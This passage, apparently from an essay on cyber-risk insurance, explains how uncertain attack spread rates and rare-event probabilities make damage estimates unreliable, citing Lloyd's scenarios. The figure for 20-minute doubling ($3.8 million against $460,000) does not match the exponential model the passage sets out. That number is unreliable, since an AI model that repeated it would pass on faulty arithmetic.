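The effect of duration on damage differs greatly between these two scenarios, even though they come from the same insurance market. They do not confirm the calculations above, because their results also depend on assumptions about the attack. Lloyd's acknowledges that attacks with such effects "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

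### No upper limit on damage

The $5 million maximum was an assumption, and the measured delays can't be used to estimate the real figure. If the doubling attack could reach 10 million machines instead of 10,000, it could do $5 billion of damage. Responders would have only about five more hours before it had compromised half the machines, because a thousandfold increase takes ten more doublings.

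Small errors in the growth rate matter too. If the attack doubled every 20 minutes instead of every 30, the loss after a five-hour response would be $3.8 million instead of $460,000. Growth measured in the first hours of one attack does not reliably rule out such a difference in the next.

Rare cases are even harder to estimate. Lloyd's puts the chance of its most severe payments attack at about one in 1,000. With a loss of $16 trillion, that attack contributes $16 billion to the total expected loss of $140 billion. If the true chance were one in 100, the total would roughly double, to about $284 billion. Insurers could not determine from records of past attacks which probability was right.
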